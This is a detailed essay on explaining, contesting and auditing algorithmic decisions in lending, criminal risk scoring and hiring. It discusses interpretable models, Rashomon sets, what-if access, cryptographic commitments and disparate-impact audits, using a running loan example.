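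Angelino and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between their lists and eight other methods, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Wang, Han and colleagues, a team that also included Rudin, tested models on twelve prediction problems in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020). The problems covered six kinds of crime over two time periods, with data from Florida and Kentucky, and black boxes were not significantly better on any of them. The models did worse when the team moved them from one state to the other, so equivant was right to ask for tests elsewhere.

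### What a court can check

A court with the rule list can redo a prediction by hand, as the refused applicant could redo her score of 38. For a 22-year-old with two prior offences, the second rule applies and the list predicts a new charge. If his lawyer shows that one of the offences was somebody else's, no rule applies and the prediction changes. The lawyer could also point out that someone aged 24 with two prior offences would get the opposite prediction, and ask why a two-year age difference should matter so much. The judge can see that the list leaves out how serious the current offence is, and allow for that herself. Rudin says COMPAS leaves it out too, and suspects that many judges don't know this.

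Secrecy has made basic facts about COMPAS hard to establish. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against black defendants. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partly reconstructed the formula and concluded that ProPublica had wrongly assumed a straight-line relationship between age and risk. Once they allowed for a curve, the score did not necessarily depend on race. The company's guide had printed an equation for one of its scores that multiplied age by a weight, but the company later called this an informal description.

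Someone can read a model's rules and still not know whether they are fair. Angelino and colleagues found that their rule lists, like COMPAS, wrongly flagged black people more often than white people. They suggest this is because the black people in the data tended to be younger and had more recorded crimes, an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6 for white people. A reader can see that the list counts prior offences, but still has to decide whether counting them is fair.

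The rule list also predicts new charges, a proxy target (a measurable stand-in for what the court cares about). Some people reoffend without facing a charge, and others face charges for things they didn't do. Wang and colleagues instead counted only charges that led to a conviction, and nobody could tell which target a model used just by reading its rules. A readable model also doesn't expose false inputs, such as the stranger's debt in the loan example. Rudin and colleagues value the rule list because people can see what it does and criticise it, but they do not recommend that courts use it.

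### Why a simple model may exist

Many engineers believe that they must give up accuracy to get a readable model. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is unavoidable, especially for data with meaningful columns such as age or income. Her theoretical reason is the Rashomon set, the many different models that fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

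{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's average error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is how much worse than f̂ a model may be and still count as good. If the lender's best model misclassifies 20% of past loans and θ is one percentage point, the set includes every model that misclassifies 21% or fewer.

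The argument starts from noise in outcomes such as loan repayment, which depends partly on illness, divorce and luck that the file doesn't record. Even the best model therefore makes many mistakes, and many other models make about as many. To show that some of these good models are simple, Semenova and colleagues first treat simplicity as a matter of chance. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 possible models are good, and that 526 of the 100,000, chosen at random, are simple. The probability that none of the simple models is good is then only about one in 200. If just 100 models were good, 5,156 would have to be simple for the probability to be that low.

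They admit that this is artificial, because simple models are not a random sample. Their more realistic version assumes that every complicated model has a simple neighbour that makes nearly the same predictions. A large enough cluster of good models must then include a simple one. But having many good models does not guarantee that such neighbours exist, so someone has to show that they do for the problem at hand. "Simple" here also means belonging to a more limited class of models, so a borrower may still be unable to follow a simple model.

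Engineers can't measure the set of models that will do well on future cases, which is the set that matters most. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods on the same data. If the methods all perform about equally well, the set is probably large, and a readable model is worth searching for. The search can be computationally hard, although CORELS took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

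In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that readable models could be equally accurate and still contradict each other. A refused applicant might therefore ask why the lender chose a model that led to her refusal. They also found that models using very few inputs could miss patterns in the data and be unfair to small groups.

### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

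An early test came in 2018, when the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the data, and her team won a prize with an additive model. Such a model works like the lender's formula, except that each input can have a curve instead of a fixed weight. An increase in income from 20 to 30 might add more points than an increase from 120 to 130, and a person can see that on the curve.

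The newer competitors are tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an additive model with several of them on health survey data. The additive model scored 0.8430 and the best foundation model scored 0.8440. The additive model took a tenth of a second to make predictions for about 88,000 people, while the foundation model took 19 minutes.

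Other results are less favourable. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when many inputs interact, for instance when a missed payment matters more for people with low incomes and short job histories. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a readable neural network that beat older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested but scored slightly below XGBoost, a popular black-box method, on three. Regulators also have no single readable method to prescribe. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best at yes-or-no predictions.

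Some researchers are trying to make foundation models more readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the last step of such a model with a weighted average of past outcomes. The modified model came within 0.2% of the original's accuracy across 55 datasets. The refused applicant could see which past borrowers counted towards her score and by how much, but the network would still determine who resembled her. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) gives each case an explicit formula, combining a general rule with a correction based on similar cases. She could check the sums, but another applicant's formula might use different weights, and she could reasonably ask why.

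Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A lawmaker could adopt this rule without deciding whether interpretable models are as accurate in general, but would have to define how close counts as equal. Rudin's weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task.

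Such a report would be useful in Michigan, where prison officials planned to start testing a new system for predicting violence on 1 December 2026. The predictions affect how freely prisoners can move and which activities they can join. Officials expect the new predictions to be about 30% more accurate, but they didn't explain in their announcement how they calculated that figure, according to *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026). If the system is a black box, Rudin's weaker rule would also require them to show how well a simple scorecard performs.

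### Images and text

For sorting photographs, Rudin's 2018 paper describes neural networks rather than a few rules. The networks identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, and they are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts that extremely complex networks now dominate both images and language, which she attributes to the lack of noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, whereas two borrowers with identical files may behave differently. With little noise, there may be far fewer equally good models to choose from.

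Her argument therefore covers some uses of language models but not others. A lender that uses a language model to assess an applicant's income and missed payments could go back to a formula. Nobody has a short formula that can interpret a statute or a letter of complaint. Some American judges have already consulted language models about the meaning of words, and although they can still use a dictionary, they have no readable model to use instead. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word "landscaping". When asked whether installing a trampoline counts, the model answered yes to some prompts and no to others, with a tidy explanation. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to similar questions with people's answers and found at best a moderate correlation.

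*AgenticSimLaw* (2026) stages a courtroom debate between language models to make predictions of reoffending explainable. The transcript has the same weakness as other reasoning that language models write, and the rule list does a similar task in four lines.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model designed to be readable. It has a layer of concepts that people can understand, drawn from a library of more than 33,000, and adds up each concept's contribution to the output. It scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The loss in performance from this design did not grow as the researchers trained larger versions.

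Steerling calculates its output from these contributions, so they are more than a post-hoc explanation. But some of the output bypasses the named concepts, and a conventional neural network still determines which concepts are present in the text. If such a model processed a letter from the refused applicant and counted "financial distress" against her, she could argue that distress should not matter, but she could not check by hand why the model detected it in her letter.

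## The view that people need justification and evidence more than explanation

If the lender used a readable model, the refused applicant could check every step in calculating her score. She might still not know why the lender chose those steps, or how to get a wrong decision reversed. Several lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists think she needs help with these problems more than she needs an account of how the model works. Some want lenders to justify their rules, and others want applicants to have evidence they can use to challenge a decision.

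### A rule can be clear and still make no sense

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two problems that people tend to conflate when they demand explanations. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous and intertwined that nobody can follow them. It is nonintuitive when people can follow the rules but can't make sense of why they hold. One study found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. A rejected candidate could fully understand a hiring rule based on this finding and still ask what her browser has to do with the work.

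A readable model shows people what its rules are, but they then rely on intuition to judge whether those rules are good. Sometimes this works. One model for predicting deaths from pneumonia treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, and anyone who knew about asthma could see that this was wrong. Patients with asthma had survived more often in the hospital data because they monitored their breathing, came in earlier and got faster treatment. If the model had instead linked skin cancer to lower risk, a doctor would have had no obvious reason to accept or reject the link, which might be an accident of the data or a real pattern that nobody had noticed. Selbst and Barocas point out that people value machine learning largely because it finds patterns beyond human intuition, so intuition helps least with the discoveries that make these models worth using.

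People can also be too easily satisfied by an explanation. In a demonstration of LIME, an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and had to look it up. They concluded that the story would have been equally convincing if the snow had been behind the other animal. This is a problem for Doshi-Velez and Kim's case for explanation, which assumes that people can recognise a bad reason.

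### Asking the lender why it chose the rule

Selbst and Barocas want decision-makers to record how and why they built a model, because nobody could discover these choices by reading its formula. For a lender, the records should cover its aims and constraints, how these shaped the model, and what staff do with the score. A lender that wants few defaults will train its model to predict default, while one that wants profit may train it to predict profit per applicant. A lender worried about costs may not collect the data it would need to assess marginalized people. A credit union might send every applicant with a 40% to 60% chance of default to a loan officer.

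Some objections have little to do with the model. A predatory lender could use an ordinary prediction of loan default to find people in neglected areas who will accept a higher interest rate than their risk warrants. This practice would be predatory even if the prediction were accurate and the model perfectly readable.

Gillian Hadfield draws a similar lesson from her loan officer in the brain scanner. She argues for justifiable AI, whose decisions somebody can defend under the rules a community already applies to lenders and officials. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017) that the legal debate was stuck on whether to explain a whole model or one person's result. Selbst and Barocas summarise the paper as arguing that other tools in the GDPR might do more for accountability than a right to explanation.

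Most researchers who build explanations would say they also want to help people assess whether a decision is justified. According to Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most work on explainability has this aim. The critics doubt that a description of the model is enough to achieve it.

The lender writes the design records, and even a careless lender can keep tidy ones. Accurate records still describe the model in general, so they won't show that someone else's debt is on one applicant's record. Huang and Grote therefore treat justification and contestation as separate tasks. The developers and the lender have to show that the model is reliable and fair enough to use on everybody, which most applicants could not check. An applicant who challenges a decision has to find the mistake in her own case, and a model that is right 95% of the time may still be wrong about her.

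### Three meanings of a correct decision

Freiesleben and colleagues have worked out in most detail what such a challenge has to prove. They start from the fact that the lender wants to know something it can't observe, namely whether the applicant will repay. Write y = 1 if she would repay and y = 0 if she would not. Let x be her true details and x̃ the details in the lender's file. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with details x repays, and p̂ the model's estimate of it. The threshold τ is the lowest chance of repayment that the lender will tolerate. There are then three decisions to compare:

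- The normatively correct decision is to approve if y = 1.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(x) > τ.
- The actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ.

Suppose the lender approves applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and 85% of people with the applicant's true details repay. The epistemically correct decision is to approve her. But her file contains the stranger's missed payment, so the model estimates her chance of repaying at 70% and the lender refuses. The refusal is also normatively incorrect if she would have repaid. If she was about to lose her job and default, the refusal was normatively correct, even though it was based on a false record.

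A decision is "normatively correct" here if it fits the principle the lender has committed itself to, such as lending to people who will repay, even if it is not morally right. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this standard because most disputes never reach a court. An applicant who negotiates with a lender has a better chance if she can show that the decision conflicts with the lender's own principle.

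They then rank four kinds of error by how strong a reason each gives for reversing the decision.

| Level | What has gone wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused somebody who would have repaid | Further evidence that the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The lender refused somebody whose true details warrant approval | Wrong facts in the file, or disagreement among equally good models |
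| Somewhere contestability | The model gives a wrong decision for the applicant or somebody very like her | A counterfactual or an Anchor, together with a correct rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for the applicant or somebody very like her | LIME, together with a correct rule of thumb |

If the file is accurate, an error at the second level implies one at the third, and an error at the third implies one at the fourth, but the reverse does not hold in either case. This pattern does not extend to the top level, because somebody whose details all pointed to default might have won the lottery and repaid.

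### What an explanation can prove

Explanations fill only the bottom two rows of the table. The argument from a counterfactual starts with the rule of thumb that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues took 1,000 German credit records, trained a model on 800 of them, and found a refused applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344. The model would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. If the two applications deserve the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them, but the explanation doesn't show whether the mistake is the refusal or the approval.

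A small invented model shows that this can really happen. Let each applicant have a score x between 0 and 1 that equals her true chance of repaying, and let the lender approve anyone above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for scores below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, so the lender refuses her, correctly. At 0.26 the estimate is 0.52 and the lender would approve, which is a mistake. She can truthfully say that a tiny change would have got her the loan and that such similar people deserve the same treatment, and she still should not have the loan. (The paper uses 0.25, which lies exactly on the threshold and so would lead to a refusal under its own definition.)

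The German example shows what a conflict looks like, but not how often a competent lender's model would produce one. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately used an overfitted model, which was right 68% of the time. Approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time, because 700 of the 1,000 borrowers were good risks.

LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. The rule of thumb here is that a higher value of an input such as income should never lower the chance of repayment. If LIME gives income a negative weight, and its simple formula fits the model closely enough, then the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere nearby. "Closely enough" means that the formula's average squared error is smaller than the variance of income's own contribution. Otherwise, the negative weight might come from LIME instead of the model. The proof also requires the inputs to vary independently in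 LIME's sample. In the invented model, an applicant with a score of 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8, and LIME would correctly report that the estimate falls as her score rises. Yet the lender rightly approves everyone whose score is within 0.1 of hers.

Anchors, a method by the inventors of LIME, looks for a few conditions that are enough to fix the model's decision in almost all nearby cases. In the German data, one Anchor combined a certain current-account status with a loan term above 31.5 months. The model refused all 83 applicants in its training data who met both conditions. Freiesleben and colleagues compared this Anchor with a rule of thumb that the lender should accept people with long loans and enough savings. Ten of the 83 also fell under that rule, so if the rule is right, the model is wrong about those ten. More generally, the model may depart from the Anchor in a share δ of the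 nearby cases the Anchor covers. If more than δ of all nearby cases fall under both the Anchor and an opposing rule, and that rule is right, the model must decide at least one of them wrongly.

The applicant could prove more than the theorem about Anchors states. If the rule of thumb is correct and covers her own case, she can prove that her refusal is wrong, not just that there is an error somewhere nearby. But she doesn't need the Anchor for this, because the rule and the refusal are enough. The paper's counterexample avoids this result only because its applicant has a score of 0.55, while the rule covers scores below 0.5.

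These results show that an explanation usually isn't enough to overturn a decision, but it may be enough to trigger a review. Huang and Grote draw this distinction between the evidence needed for each, and they consider a decision contestable once the applicant has enough to trigger a review. The applicant who asked for 1,344 has a reasonable claim to one, because a lender that would stand by a loan of 1,382 ought to explain why it refused her a smaller one. Freiesleben and colleagues would reply that most models make errors somewhere, so we learn little from finding one. That is a fair reason not to reverse the decision automatically, but a reviewer might well want to know about an error this close to the applicant's own case.

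### Three kinds of evidence that might reverse a decision

The first ground that Freiesleben and colleagues accept is disagreement among equally good models. Some of the choices a lender makes in training a model, such as the random starting point, are arbitrary, and different choices produce different models that the data support equally well. Semenova and colleagues collect models with similar error rates, but Freiesleben and colleagues require the models to come from the same selection process, so that they also share the modeller's background knowledge.

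Suppose the lender draws 100 such models at random, and 30 approve the applicant while 70 refuse her. If approval is epistemically correct, 70 of the models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. Either way at least 30% are wrong, which is the whole of the theorem:

chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(chance of approval, chance of refusal)

The estimated lower bound is therefore 0.30. It holds only if the applicant's file is accurate, the 100 models are independent random draws, the lender's own model is a draw from the same process, and the lender has no good reason to think its model is better than the rest. The estimate tends to be slightly too low when the sample is small.

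The 0.30 refers to the models the lender might have drawn, not to the chance that this particular refusal is wrong. If refusal is correct, the 30 models that approve her are wrong and the lender's actual decision is right. Agreement between models also proves little, because 100 models that all use the stranger's debt in her file might all refuse her, and the bound would be zero. A 70 to 30 split in favour of refusal is a better reason for the lender to look at her case again before relying on one model than it is to approve her.

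The second ground is a wrong fact in the file. If the model is epistemically correct and the applicant can prove that an error in her recorded details changed the decision, then the decision was epistemically incorrect. In the original formula, removing the stranger's missed payment raises her score from 38 to 58. The mathematics is trivial, but the lender could not resist the argument without questioning the model it relies on. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to be able to see the facts used about them and to test altered inputs on the system, which they call what-if access.

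The third is overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that were left out of the model. A student flagged for cheating by a program can produce early drafts and a version history. A loan applicant might produce a contract for a better job. The lender will rarely have a model that includes such facts, so the applicant has to argue that they raise her chance of repaying enough to justify the loan, and the two sides negotiate.

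Freiesleben and colleagues support this view with a theorem that more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, provided the predictions make the best possible use of it. Their proof works only when the decision threshold is 0.5. At a higher threshold, more evidence can increase the number of wrong decisions. For example, if a lender approves anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and 200 applicants each have an 85% chance, it approves all of them and 30 default, so it makes 30 wrong decisions. If new evidence splits the applicants into 100 with a 95% chance and 100 with a 75% chance, the lender approves the first group, of whom 5 default, and refuses the second, of whom 75 would have repaid, so it makes 80 wrong decisions.

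The principle still holds if mistakes carry the weights that the threshold implies. A lender that requires an 80% chance of repayment treats a bad loan as four times as costly as turning away a good borrower. With those weights, the extra evidence lowers the cost from 120 to 95, which serves the lender's aims, but it can leave more good borrowers without loans. The theorem also assumes that the lender sees the extra facts about everyone, whereas a real applicant will submit only the evidence that helps her.

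Freiesleben and colleagues think that people in Europe may already have rights to all this evidence. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), called the GDPR's right to contest solely automated decisions "barely articulated". The same provision also lets people express their point of view, and Freiesleben and colleagues read this as covering overruling evidence. They rely on a non-binding recital for the duty to correct inaccuracies and minimise errors. They accept that training many models, opening systems to queries and answering every submission would cost money and might expose trade secrets. They reply that perhaps a lender should not automate the decision if it cannot support challenges properly.

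### Five ways a challenge can fail

Good evidence doesn't help a loan applicant if nobody will consider it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) lists five points at which a challenge to a lender's decision can fail. The lender may give no reason, or give one that the applicant can't check, such as "insufficient credit history". The applicant may have proof of a mistake but nowhere to submit it, or the appeals office may have no published standards and decide as it pleases. Even if she wins, the credit bureau may never correct her record. Explanation addresses the first problem, and Stewart argues that research and regulation have concentrated on it at the expense of the other four.

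Stewart, who also analysed 168 legal cases, proposes what-if access for people who can't check the reasons they are given. Anyone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their application and receive a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank for each, but nothing about the model's internal workings. The company would have to run these on the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the applicant.

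An alteration would give grounds for appeal in any of four situations:

- It reverses the decision.
- It moves the applicant by more than 15 percentile points.
- It moves an applicant who is within 10 points of the threshold by more than 5 points.
- It is one of at least three alterations whose effects fit a known pattern of discrimination.

In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old engineer called Maria scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer must then explain why the year should matter. Her appeal could still fail, because the employer might have a good answer.

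The numbers are provisional. Stewart set the 15-point limit to stay above random variation, which informal testing put at roughly 2 to 5 points. A harder problem is deciding which alterations should make no difference. An employer might say that "25 years" of experience is more informative than "extensive" experience, and the dispute may be about whether that is right. Stewart leaves such questions to an adjudicator. Companies could also make the test version behave better than the real one, as some carmakers did in emissions tests, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced tests.

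Huang and Grote reached a similar proposal in August 2026 by asking how much a single counterfactual can help with different kinds of mistake. It helps most with discrimination, if the applicant happens to get the right one. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was turned down after personality tests. Learning that he would have been hired with a better test score would have helped him challenge the decision, though he would still have had to connect his score to his illness and show that the illness didn't affect his work. A statement that he needed more experience might have been just as true but no help to him.

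This undermines Wachter and colleagues' hope that one kind of explanation could serve both recourse and contestation. Advice on getting a better result next time should mention things people can change, whereas a discrimination claim usually concerns things they can't easily change, such as race or age. Discrimination may also appear only when several characteristics are changed together. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were changed, but accept a white man with the same record. With six such characteristics, each with one alternative, there are 63 combinations to test, more than Stewart's 50 queries would cover.

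Counterfactuals are less helpful when a generally accurate model doesn't suit one person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets often lack iron. He has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so he objects that the pattern doesn't apply to him. The example shows, more strongly than they intended, how much medical knowledge he would need to contest the prediction, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, and the model might therefore be right about him for a different reason.

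For plain mistakes in the data, they think the lender should show people their records and ask if the records are correct. For everything else, they would combine a limited number of queries with help from case workers who know the law and the subject. They admit this would be expensive, and that more queries would make it easier for someone to copy the model or infer private data from it.

### Whether what-if access is another kind of explanation

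Defenders of explanation can fairly say that they had already proposed much of this. The working group suggested changing one input and running the system again to see whether the decision changes. Selbst and Barocas describe older proposals for interactive models. They also describe a credit score simulator that lets people see how a new loan or a foreclosure would affect their score. An answer to a what-if query is a counterfactual explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues come close to conceding this, because they base the legal case for what-if access on the GDPR's right to an explanation, which they read as covering any evidence that helps a person understand the decision.

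The applicant, rather than the lender, asks the question, so she can test what she suspects, whereas a lender can pick a harmless counterfactual. Stewart would also require the company to justify itself after certain answers. These differences are real, but they concern power and procedure more than the kind of information involved.

The theorem about counterfactuals also applies to the answers to the applicant's queries. If she learns that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, she knows only that the payment mattered. Any applicant with a missed payment who was honestly refused might get the same answer. She wins because she can also prove that the debt belongs to somebody else, using a bank statement or an identity document from outside the system. She can use what-if access to find out which proof is worth looking for.

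It could also mislead her. Selbst and Barocas warned in 2018 that interactive tools for complicated models might "do more to placate than elucidate". A person who tries a few changes will tend to settle on the simplest pattern that fits the answers, such as "income is what counts", even though the effect of income may depend on many other factors. This matters less if she wants to test one suspected error than if she wants to understand the model.

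### When the lender's own norms are unclear

The framework of Freiesleben and colleagues judges decision-makers by their own principles, so it can't be applied unless they have some. This makes it hard to apply to the lender whose managers disagreed about the purpose of the score. Suppose the applicant's file is accurate, including the missed payment. Of the people with her details, 75% repay in full, but 85% are profitable once the lender counts late fees. With an approval threshold of 80%, refusing her is epistemically correct if the lender cares about repayment, and approving her is correct if it cares about profit. Neither decision is an error until someone decides what y stands for.

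Disagreement among models won't reveal that the objective is unclear. A hundred models trained to predict repayment might all refuse a loan applicant, and a hundred trained to predict profit might all approve her, so the estimated bound is zero within each group. The effect of overruling evidence also depends on the lender's objective. If the applicant proves that she has a new job and will pay on time from now on, a manager who cares about repayment should be pleased, while one who was counting on late fees may want her less.

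If the file contains a wrong fact, the applicant can hold the lender to the formula it used without asking what the formula was for. If the missed payment belongs to a stranger, she would score 58 under that formula, and also under the version that deducts only 5 points for a missed payment. The theorem about wrong facts assumes that the model is right about some target, but a lender that refuses to apply its own formula to the true facts would be hard to defend whatever its goal. The Harvard working group recommended explanation for both unclear objectives and erroneous inputs, but the critics' method can handle erroneous inputs if the applicant has proof, and has much more difficulty with unclear objectives.

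An unsettled goal also helps the lender in a dispute. It can wait to see the applicant's evidence and then claim it was pursuing a goal that her evidence doesn't address. The records that Selbst and Barocas want would make this harder, because the lender would have to write down its goal before it rejected anyone. If the records show that the managers never agreed on a goal, the applicant has learned something important about the lender, but she still can't show that it should have approved her.

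A lender may also have a clear but indefensible goal. If it openly aims to make as much money as possible from people who can't borrow anywhere else, a ruinous interest rate may be correct by the lender's own norms. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside. To challenge the rate, the borrower would need a rule from outside the lender, such as a law against predatory lending.

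## The view that proof, testing and strict liability can do without explanation

A court can enforce a cap on interest rates without knowing how a lender's model works, because it only has to compare the rate in the contract with the cap. Some lawyers and computer scientists think companies could be held accountable for much of what their AI systems do in a similar way, without explaining individual decisions. They would require companies to prove that they followed their own rules, let auditors count who receives favorable and unfavorable decisions, and make companies pay for injuries whatever their reasons.

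### Proving that the lender followed its rule

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, want organisations to guarantee procedural regularity, which means deciding every case under a rule fixed in advance. They argue that an organisation can prove it has done this without revealing the rule. Publishing a rule does not show that the organisation used it, and Kroll and colleagues point out that people can still wonder whether an official singled them out on a whim. There are also good reasons to keep some rules secret, since tax cheats would study an audit rule and competitors would copy a lender's formula.

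Their first tool is a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a document in a sealed envelope. A common way to make one is to compute

c = H(m, r)

Here m is the document, r is a long random number used as the opening key, and H is a hash function. A hash function turns any file into a short string, and nobody knows how to run it backwards. Someone who sees only c learns nothing useful about m. If the lender later reveals m and r, anyone can recompute c and check that it matches. The lender can't swap the document, because finding another one that gives the same c is practically impossible.

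In the loan example, the lender makes three commitments:

- A seals the rule, which is to approve anyone for whom 40 + 0.5 × income − 20 × missed payments is at least 50.
- B seals the applicant's record, an income of 36 and one missed payment.
- C seals the result, a score of 38 and a refusal.

The lender publishes A before it receives any applications, perhaps in a newspaper. It then can't tailor the rule to somebody it dislikes, for instance by deducting points for a particular combination of postcode, gender and birth month. If the applicant and her neighbour both receive letters that refer to the same A, they know the lender claims to have used the same rule for both.

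Nothing so far prevents the lender from sealing a blank page. A court could later demand the opening key and, if the lender had lost it, assume that the contents would have hurt the lender's case, but Kroll and colleagues want people to be able to check straight away. The lender therefore adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that applying the rule in A to the record in B gives the result in C, and reveals nothing else about the envelopes' contents.

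In one textbook method, the lender breaks the calculation into tiny steps and writes a table of possible inputs and results for each. The steps are those of a general-purpose calculator, so the tables reveal neither the rule nor the record. The lender puts the entries into a secret code, shuffles the rows and seals each entry separately. A checker then tosses a coin. On heads, the lender opens every table and reveals the code, so the checker can see that the tables are correct but not which rows the lender used. On tails, the lender opens only the rows it used, so the checker can see that each result feeds into the next step but can't read the coded values. A cheating lender can't prepare for both outcomes, so each toss has at least an even chance of exposing it. With a fresh code for every toss, its chance of going undetected through 20 tosses is less than one in a million.

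The same technique can prove other facts about the rule. If the lender's program also runs every application with the gender reversed, the proof can show that the result stayed the same. Kroll and colleagues accept that their methods can be too inefficient for some applications.

A lottery is the strongest example for this approach, because there is no reason why one ticket wins and another loses. The American government runs a lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas a year, and some applicants suspect that officials favour certain people. For the 2012 fiscal year, it first announced the wrong results because of programming errors and lax management. Nobody could rerun the draw to check it, because the software took new random numbers from the operating system each time. Kroll and colleagues propose that the State Department commit in advance to its software and the list of applications, then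 derive every random number from one starting value, chosen partly at a public ceremony. Others could then verify the draw, but it would be harder to prove that officials had not added invented applicants.

The loan applicant has a similar problem, because the proof would work just as well if her file contained a stranger's debt. The commitment would still help her, since the lender could open B for her without revealing its formula and couldn't secretly change her file after she complained.

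The proof also doesn't show that the rule is good. Kroll and colleagues say that verification compares software with its specification, which may itself be incomplete, unlawful or bad policy. They warn programmers not to expect a complete specification from the law. Legislators often leave a statute vague because they can't agree on the details or can't foresee every case, and judges fill the gaps afterwards. If an agency automates a vague law, a programmer has to fill the gaps, even though programmers may know little about the policy and voters can't remove them. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend building systems that a court can review later.

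This partly answers the objection in the 2017 table of accountability tools that proofs fail wherever nobody can formalise the problem. The lender whose managers disagree about its goal still has a formula, and can prove that it applied the formula to everyone, though not that the formula serves the goal. It could also seal a statement of its purpose in the same envelope, which would stop it from naming a more convenient goal in a later dispute.

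### Counting who gets approved

A statistical audit examines many results and needs no access to the model. In American law, such figures matter most in cases of disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral falls much harder on one protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose an auditor collects these results from the lender:

| | Applications | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
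| White applicants | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Black applicants | 200 | 84 | 42% |

The second rate is 70% of the first. American employment regulators have used a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, and the lender's ratio falls below that threshold. If race were unrelated to approval, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one audit in 10,000.

The auditor then separates the applicants by payment history:

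| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 288 of 400 (72%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| At least one missed payment | 12 of 100 (12%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |

Within each row, the lender approves both groups at the same rate. The overall gap arises because half of the black applicants have a missed payment on file, compared with a fifth of the white applicants. The remaining questions are whether the lender needs to penalise missed payments so heavily, and whether another rule would predict repayment as well with a smaller gap. An auditor can test other rules, but she can't determine from the figures how much accuracy the lender ought to give up to narrow the gap.

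The second table could also be misleading if the credit files contain errors. If a credit bureau attached strangers' debts to black applicants' files more often than to white applicants' files, the rates within each row could still match, because the table sorts people by what is in their files. To find the errors, the auditor would have to compare a sample of files with people's actual payments. If 4 files in 200 were wrong, she could estimate that about 2% of all files were. But she couldn't tell the refused applicant whether her own file was wrong unless she had checked it.

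Doshi-Velez and colleagues object that statistics cannot assign blame for a particular decision, and the first table shows why. At the white approval rate, the lender would have approved 120 black applicants, 36 more than it did. It refused 116, and the table doesn't identify which 36 of them it would have approved. A court could order the lender to reconsider all 116, but the audit provides no grounds for deciding each case.

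Acting on an audit may also be legally risky for an organisation. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Court accepted that an employer may consider fairness to all races while designing a test. Kroll and colleagues conclude that it is safest to design against discrimination from the start.

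They also have technical doubts about audits. An outsider who only compares inputs with outputs learns little about why two results differ, or about inputs she hasn't tried, even very similar ones. She can't count on software to answer these questions either, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property.

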